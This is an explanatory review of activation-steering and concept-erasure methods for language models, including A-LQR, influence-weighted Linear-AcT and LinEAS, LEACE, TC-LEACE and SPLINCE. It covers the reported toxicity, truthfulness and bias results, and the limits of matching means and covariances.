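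Their prediction uses Jacobians, matrices that give the approximate change in a layer's output for a small change in its input. If a layer had nearly the same Jacobian for every text, researchers could compute it once and reuse it. To check how much Jacobians vary between texts, Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 at each layer of Gemma2-2B and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but were lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, they were about 0.5 in the middle layers.

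This only moderately supports reusing one Jacobian, especially in the middle layers, where steering often works best. The score also compares only the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most, so two layers could score 1 even if different inputs triggered those outputs.

The steering method, A-LQR, starts with the difference of means at each layer, scaled to a vector v of length 1. It measures how strongly an activation h expresses the concept by vᵀh and compares this with a chosen value β. It then adds

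(β − vᵀh)Kv

to the layer's output, where K is a fixed matrix for that layer. To find these matrices, Skifstad and colleagues work backwards from the last layer. They minimise a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the desired activations and the squared sizes of the edits.

The factor β − vᵀh makes the edit smaller as the activation approaches the desired value, and an activation already at that value gets no edit. This also keeps edits from piling up across layers. Suppose ten layers pass their input on unchanged and a mean shift of 2 is applied at each. The activation moves by 20 in total. If each layer instead closes half the remaining gap, starting from a gap of 2, the activation moves by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and never by more than 2 in total.

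A-LQR pushes activations harder the further they fall short of the target, so it tends to bring them all towards the same value along v. It isn't designed to match the target's spread.

Skifstad and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the edited activations can stray from the planned path. Each layer adds an error that grows with the square of the current deviation, and the edits at later layers can shrink it. The bound held in ten test runs on Gemma2-2B. Because they estimated its constants from sampled runs, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for every prompt.

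The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, averaged over five runs, with the perplexity of the output in brackets. S-PID uses the same desired values as A-LQR but reacts to errors without predicting the effect on later layers:

| Model | Unedited | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.16 (8.95) | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.92 (8.77) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.18 (12.26) |
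| Llama3-8B | 5.14 (6.74) | 0.72 (7.92) | 1.04 (7.46) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.12 (8.35) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.30) | 3.64 (10.03) | 0.78 (8.94) | 0.60 (8.17) | 0.12 (9.01) |

A-LQR left the least toxicity on every model. On Gemma2-2B it also had the highest perplexity of the eight steering methods tested, but on Qwen2.5-14B it was about as fluent as Linear-AcT. Prediction seems to help less on a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B, toxicity was 0.28% with S-PID and 0.22% with A-LQR.

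The same test gives mixed evidence about rescaling. Linear-AcT did far better than Mean-AcT on Qwen2.5-14B, where Mean-AcT failed completely, but slightly worse on the other two models.

On TruthfulQA, A-LQR's gains came with a larger drop in MMLU. On Qwen2.5-14B, A-LQR raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53.2 to 76.3 but lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 71.7%. Linear-AcT's combined score on the same model was 53.7. On Qwen2.5-32B, A-LQR raised the combined score from 55.3 to 84.7 and lowered MMLU from 82.8% to 75.4%.

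### Giving some texts more weight

All these maps give every text in a group equal weight, though some texts express the concept more clearly than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) weights the texts using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a given text had counted for more in its training.

They first write prompts with two possible completions, one containing the concept and one not. A text scores highly if extra training on it would make the first completion more likely relative to the second, without much change to the model's predictions on ordinary text, represented by 100 extracts from Wikipedia. They score each text separately at each layer and convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

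The Linear-AcT fit then uses these weights. In the earlier example, the source values were −1, 0 and 1 and the target values were 2, 3 and 7, which gave a slope of 2.5 and an offset of 4. If the target values have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the value 7 takes up half of the target's quantiles, so the slope becomes 2.38 and the offset 4.75. To remove a concept, Dixon and colleagues weight the source texts instead.

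Weighting has a cost, because it makes the sample smaller in effect. The effective sample size is

1/(w₁² + … + w_n²),

which equals n when all the weights are the same. For 1,000 toxic comments, it was between 10 and 100 in the middle layers. If the comments are otherwise equally variable, the sampling error of the mean is then about 3 to 10 times as large as with equal weights.

Dixon and colleagues added the weights to both Linear-AcT and LinEAS, the version that trains every layer together. They fitted the maps to comments from the Jigsaw collection and used a judge model to find the percentage of toxic text on Jigsaw and two other sets of prompts:

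| Model | Method | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts | Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 34.4 | 10.7 | 21.9 | 32.3 | 55.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 8.3 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 32.4 | 52.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT, weighted | 3.1 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 51.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | LinEAS | 9.5 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | LinEAS, weighted | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
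| Llama3.2-3B | None | 26.8 | 12.3 | 22.4 | 24.2 | 56.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Linear-AcT | 25.7 | 7.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Linear-AcT, weighted | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.5 | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B | LinEAS | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 25.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | LinEAS, weighted | 5.2 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 55.4 |

Weighting improved LinEAS with little downside, but mainly on the kind of text used to fit it. On Jigsaw, it cut toxicity by 81% for one model and 49% for the other, compared with 12% to 17% on the other two sets. Each set has about 1,000 prompts, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

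Weighted Linear-AcT did much more damage, and on Llama it lowered MMLU accuracy almost to chance. When the aim was to add a concept, weighting cut the method's success rate on Llama from 25.1% to 2.9% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia to about 185,000. The small effective sample may have made the closed-form slopes unreliable.

Leaving the first and last layers unedited limited the damage. For weighted Linear-AcT on Llama, MMLU recovered from 27.6% to 52.4%, while toxicity on Jigsaw rose from 17.7% to 22.0%. On Gemma, the same change improved both perplexity and toxicity. But it made adding concepts to Llama much harder, cutting the success rate of unweighted LinEAS from 28.7% to 7.5%.

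On TruthfulQA, weighting raised Linear-AcT's MC1 score by about three percentage points on both Gemma and Llama when the map was fitted to 32 pairs of answers. With 1,024 pairs, weighting left MC1 unchanged on Gemma and lowered it by two points on Llama. MC2 improved in every case.

Weighting texts by how far their activations lie along a difference of means would take much less computation. Dixon and colleagues compared this ranking with the influence scores and found a correlation of only 0.32 across texts, so the two methods weight texts differently. They didn't steer with the difference-of-means weights, so it is unclear whether the influence calculation itself produced the gains.

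## Does matching two groups of texts change the intended concept?

If two groups of texts differ only in the intended concept, an edit that matches the target group perfectly changes only that concept. Groups of real texts usually also differ in topic, length and style. If a topic is more common in one group, the means differ, and if one group covers more topics, the covariances differ. A map that matches more statistics can therefore transfer more unwanted differences.

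### When men and women have different jobs

Suppose a researcher wants to change the gender represented in an activation from male to female. The source group is men's biographies, half about surgeons and half about nurses. The target group is women's biographies, 10% about surgeons and 90% about nurses. One coordinate of the activation represents gender. Another is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated within each group.

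The profession coordinate has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 in the source, and mean 0.1 and variance 0.09 in the target. A mean shift therefore subtracts 0.4 from it. The mean-and-covariance map also multiplies each deviation by √(0.09/0.25) = 0.6. The table shows where the profession coordinate ends up:

| Biography | Unedited | Mean shift | Mean-and-covariance map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
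| Male nurse | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

If the later layers produce text about surgery whenever this coordinate exceeds 0.5, the mean shift keeps the male surgeon a surgeon, but the mean-and-covariance map turns him into a nurse. Matching the covariance makes the unwanted change worse here because the women's jobs vary less than the men's.

The biography test by Singh and colleagues had the same risk, since it moved the activations for all men's biographies towards those for all women's. But training a new classifier on the edited activations could hide much of the damage. In the example, a new classifier with a threshold of 0.2 would still separate every surgeon from every nurse after either edit.

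One remedy is to compare men and women within each profession and average the differences. In the example, this leaves the profession coordinate unchanged. When Xenos and colleagues planted a misleading topic in their training texts, the edit that used topic labels also scored higher than their automatic filter. But the remedy requires a label for profession and for every other property that differs between the groups.

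### Matching a group and predicting one text

Even without such differences, matching two groups doesn't show what the model would have computed if one text had been different. Suppose two toxic comments have activations −1 and 1 in a single coordinate, and the model computes 3 and 1 for their civil rewrites. The source mean is 0, the target mean is 2, and both variances are 1, so the mean-and-covariance map adds 2, which sends −1 to 1 and 1 to 3. The edited group matches the target exactly, but each comment gets the activation of the other comment's rewrite.

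The map h → 2 − h gives the same mean and variance and sends both comments to the right place, but the rule of least change excludes it. Telling which map is right requires texts paired with their own rewrites, because the groups' moments don't record which civil text belongs to which toxic one.

### Where the average difference misleads

Paired data of this kind show how well the average difference describes individual texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) pairs the two answers to each multiple-choice question, following Panickssery and colleagues. The study used 36 sets of 1,000 questions about a model's personality and behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. The difference between a question's two activations is the change that switching the answer causes in the model. For each behaviour, Braun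 averaged 250 of these differences at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and added the result to the activations on 500 new questions.

Steering usually helped on average, but on about a third of the questions it made the answer showing the behaviour less likely. The share of such questions ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another.

If the later layers measured the behaviour with one linear score, a mean shift would move every question the same way. The answer letters may partly explain why this doesn't happen. A vector that made the model favour "A" would increase the measured behaviour when A is the answer that shows it and decrease it when B is. Braun reports that earlier researchers traced some of the unreliability to such preferences, even though their training data were balanced.

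#### Two predictors of success

Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions. Let Δᵢ be the difference for question i and v their average. Then

average of ‖Δᵢ‖² = ‖v‖² + average of ‖Δᵢ − v‖².

The first term on the right is the part that all the questions share, and the second is how much they disagree. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour were equally long, the shared part would make up about a quarter of the total for the most steerable behaviours and less than a sixteenth for the least steerable.

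The other predictor was d′, which measures how well the groups separate along the difference of means. Both predictors correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

But agreement between the differences isn't enough to make steering reliable. Braun also tried six other ways of writing the training prompts. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable. This is probably because the instruction adds the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference has much to do with the behaviour. Across all seven kinds of prompt, steering moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way.

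Hundia and colleagues found a similar gap between groups and single texts when models wrote open-ended answers. They could still use d′ to find good layers, since trying the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 90% to 100% of the best achievable improvement, depending on which tokens supplied the training activations. But the position of a single answer's activation along the difference of means did not consistently predict whether steering had worked on that answer. It did predict this in multiple-choice tests when the groups were well separated.

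#### What matching the covariance could repair

Braun concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. Braun leaves open whether the conclusion extends to the mean-and-covariance map.

That map could correct some kinds of disagreement. Suppose the source activations are again −1 and 1, but the model computes 1.5 and 2.5 for the rewrites. The individual differences are 2.5 and 1.5, so no single shift is right for both texts. The target has half the source's standard deviation, so the map multiplies by 0.5 and adds 2, which gives exactly 1.5 and 2.5. This works because the rewrites keep the order of the originals. Matching the spread doesn't help when the rewrites reverse that order, as in the earlier example.

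Matching covariances is also unlikely to help where the groups overlap along the difference of means. Braun found that the two groups had similarly shaped distributions along that line, so there is little difference in spread to correct. The groups may still differ in spread in other directions, which Braun did not measure. If the groups also differ in topic or answer letter, that difference becomes part of the difference of means, and matching covariances cannot remove it.

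### Equal overall, unequal within each class

The mean shift causes another problem in the biography example. Men and women now have the same average profession coordinate, 0.1, but male surgeons are at 0.6 and female surgeons at 1, while male nurses are at −0.4 and female nurses at 0. Anyone who knows a person's occupation can therefore determine their gender from this coordinate. Before the shift, the coordinate added no information about gender once the occupation was known.

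He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage and prove that it is unavoidable under common conditions. Take any linear score of the edited activations, and suppose that men and women in the same occupation have the same average score, a for nurses and a + d for surgeons. If a share p of the men and a share q of the women are surgeons, the overall averages are a + pd and a + qd. They differ by

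(p − q)d.

Men and women can have equal mean scores both overall and within each occupation only if surgeons are equally common in both groups, or if surgeons and nurses have the same mean score.

Matching the covariance doesn't avoid the conflict. In the example, the mean-and-covariance map leaves male surgeons 0.6 below female surgeons and male nurses 0.2 below female nurses. Matching the whole distributions perfectly wouldn't avoid it either. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if the edited activations are independent of gender but still carry information about occupation, they must reveal gender to someone who knows the occupation.

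#### The test on chest X-rays

The researchers tested this with image models, using LEACE to make the means equal. Their main dataset contained 19,237 chest X-rays. The models had to detect a collapsed lung, and the researchers tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

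They also tried a variant called TC-LEACE, which removes the differences within each diagnosis and leaves the difference that follows from the diagnosis itself. In the biography example, it would leave the profession coordinate alone. The table shows how often each classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. In the attacks on tube status, the attacker knows the diagnosis:

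| Classifier | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube status, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube status, strongest attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced linear detection of collapsed lungs much more, but it hid the tubes no better from someone who knew the diagnosis. After LEACE, the linear classifier was also worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with tubes than in untreated ones. The male surgeon's shift towards the nurses is the same kind of error.

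Some of the remaining leakage in the table comes from applying the edit to new images. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE to the same images they attacked, the linear attack still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 for TC-LEACE. The proof predicts this linear leakage, which is small. Most of what the strongest attack recovered was nonlinear information, which neither edit is designed to remove.

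On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them only weakly associated, TC-LEACE had an advantage only on the strongly associated pairs. The planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Keeping the information a task needs

An earlier method addresses the damage to the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, derive an edit known as SPLINCE, which their first preprint spells SPLICE. Let z be the label for the concept to remove and y the label for the task. After centring the activations h, SPLINCE multiplies them by a matrix P that satisfies

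P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y).

SPLINCE uses a matrix that makes the two groups' means equal, as in LEACE, and preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. Of all the matrices that do both, it picks the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations. The two conditions conflict only if the activations' covariance with the concept label overlaps their covariance with the task label, for example when both point in the same direction.

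In the biography example, let z be 1 for men and y be 1 for surgeons. Suppose men and women are equally common and the gender coordinate averages 1 for men and 0 for women. Then, with the gender coordinate first, Cov(h, z) is (0.25, 0.10) and Cov(h, y) is (0.10, 0.21). In two dimensions, only one P satisfies the conditions, and its rows are (−0.235, 0.588) and (−0.494, 1.235).

The second row gives the new profession coordinate, which is 1.24 higher for surgeons than for nurses of the same gender, so the information about occupation survives. But the coordinate is also 0.49 lower for men than for women in the same occupation. He and colleagues show that this gender difference follows from the method's conditions. If the means are equal overall and the task information remains, an association between task and concept forces a difference within at least one class. SPLINCE therefore overcomes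 the objection that erasure discards useful information, but it can't prevent conditional leakage.

#### Gender as stereotype and gender as fact

Holstege and colleagues prove that a new linear classifier makes the same predictions whether it is trained after SPLINCE or LEACE, as long as training doesn't penalise large weights (regularisation). Both edits remove the same direction, and the new weights compensate for any other difference. The choice between them matters when the later weights stay fixed, as they do in a language model.

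To test this, they edited the last layer of three Llama models, which then continued sentences such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession word has one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men, and another for how far its meaning does. "Waiter" has a high factual score, for example, and "waitress" a low one. The aim was to remove the influence of stereotypes but keep that of the facts. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when each score rises by one:

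| Model | Stereotype, unedited | Stereotype, LEACE | Stereotype, SPLINCE | Fact, unedited | Fact, LEACE | Fact, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

A factor of 1 means no influence. Both edits brought the factor for stereotypes close to 1, overshooting slightly. LEACE also weakened the influence of the facts, most on Llama 3 8B. SPLINCE preserved more of the factual influence, but still weakened it on Llama 3 and made it stronger than before on the Llama 2 models. Preserving a covariance in the activations evidently doesn't preserve the behaviour that depends on it. The researchers add that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where steering methods often work.

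### Which moments a network uses

All these edits assume that a network responds to the statistics they change. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by adding successively higher powers, shows when this is true. If a network computes a smooth score f from one coordinate with mean μ and variance σ², its average score is

f(μ) + ½ f″(μ)σ² + ⅙ f‴(μ) × (average cubed deviation) + …,

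where f″ and f‴ are the second and third derivatives. If f is a straight line, only the mean matters. If it curves, the variance matters too, and for more complicated functions so do the higher moments. The formula can't tell us how large each term is in a real network.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) measured this in image classifiers in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They treated each picture as a list of pixel values and fitted a map that gave pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, the mean and covariance of another, such as trucks. They showed the edited pictures to networks at many points during training on ordinary pictures, and counted how often each network chose the target class.

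After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the target class, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The networks then became less sensitive to the mean and covariance. By the end of training, at about 65,000 steps, the share had often dropped below 10%, because the networks recognised the original object despite its new statistics. The share declined little on very simple pictures, such as handwritten digits.

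A map that matched each pixel's distribution separately, as coordinate-wise steering does for activations, gave a similar rise and fall, peaking after about 500 steps. The pattern agrees with *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022), which found that image networks rely first on means and covariances and only later on higher-order statistics.

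To test language models, Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense text with the right frequencies of single tokens, or of pairs of neighbouring tokens, but no other structure. These frequencies correspond to the first and second moments of the input vectors. The Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, quickly became better at predicting such text and then got worse, much as the image networks had. Later in training, the larger models improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer the frequencies from the text in their context.

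This is a reason not to assume that a trained network will treat edited activations as target activations once their means and covariances match. But it is indirect evidence about steering, because the researchers edited pixels and did not match one group of texts to another. Middle layers may represent a concept much more simply than pixels represent an aeroplane, and the success of mean shifts in fully trained language models suggests that they do for some concepts. A direct test would be to match the hidden activations of one group of texts to the means and covariances of another, then check at several points in training whether the later layers respond as they do to the other group.

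### Is a change in behaviour enough?

A defender of steering could reply that none of this matters if the model behaves as intended. Someone who wants fewer insults doesn't need the exact activation that a polite version of the prompt would have produced. The toxicity results partly support this. Simple mean shifts removed most toxic continuations from several models, with modest effects on perplexity and exam scores.

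The reply is weaker when the test covers only the intended behaviour. LEACE and SPLINCE look almost equally good on Llama 3 8B when judged by stereotypes alone. Only the separate measure of factual gender shows that LEACE weakened the influence of the facts much more than SPLINCE did. General checks such as perplexity might miss this, since few sentences depend on whether someone is a waiter or a waitress.

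Averages over many prompts can also hide failures. In Braun's tests, most behaviours increased on average even though many individual answers moved the wrong way. A lower overall rate may be all a developer needs for toxicity, but it is not enough when a system has to refuse a particular dangerous request.

The reply also doesn't apply when researchers use an edit to explain a model. Suppose they edit the activations for a man's biography towards the female group, and the model becomes less likely to call the person a surgeon. The edit may have caused this by moving the profession coordinate, as it did in the worked example, so the result doesn't establish that the model is gender-biased. To find out whether it is, they would have to rewrite the biography with only the gender changed and run the model on both versions.
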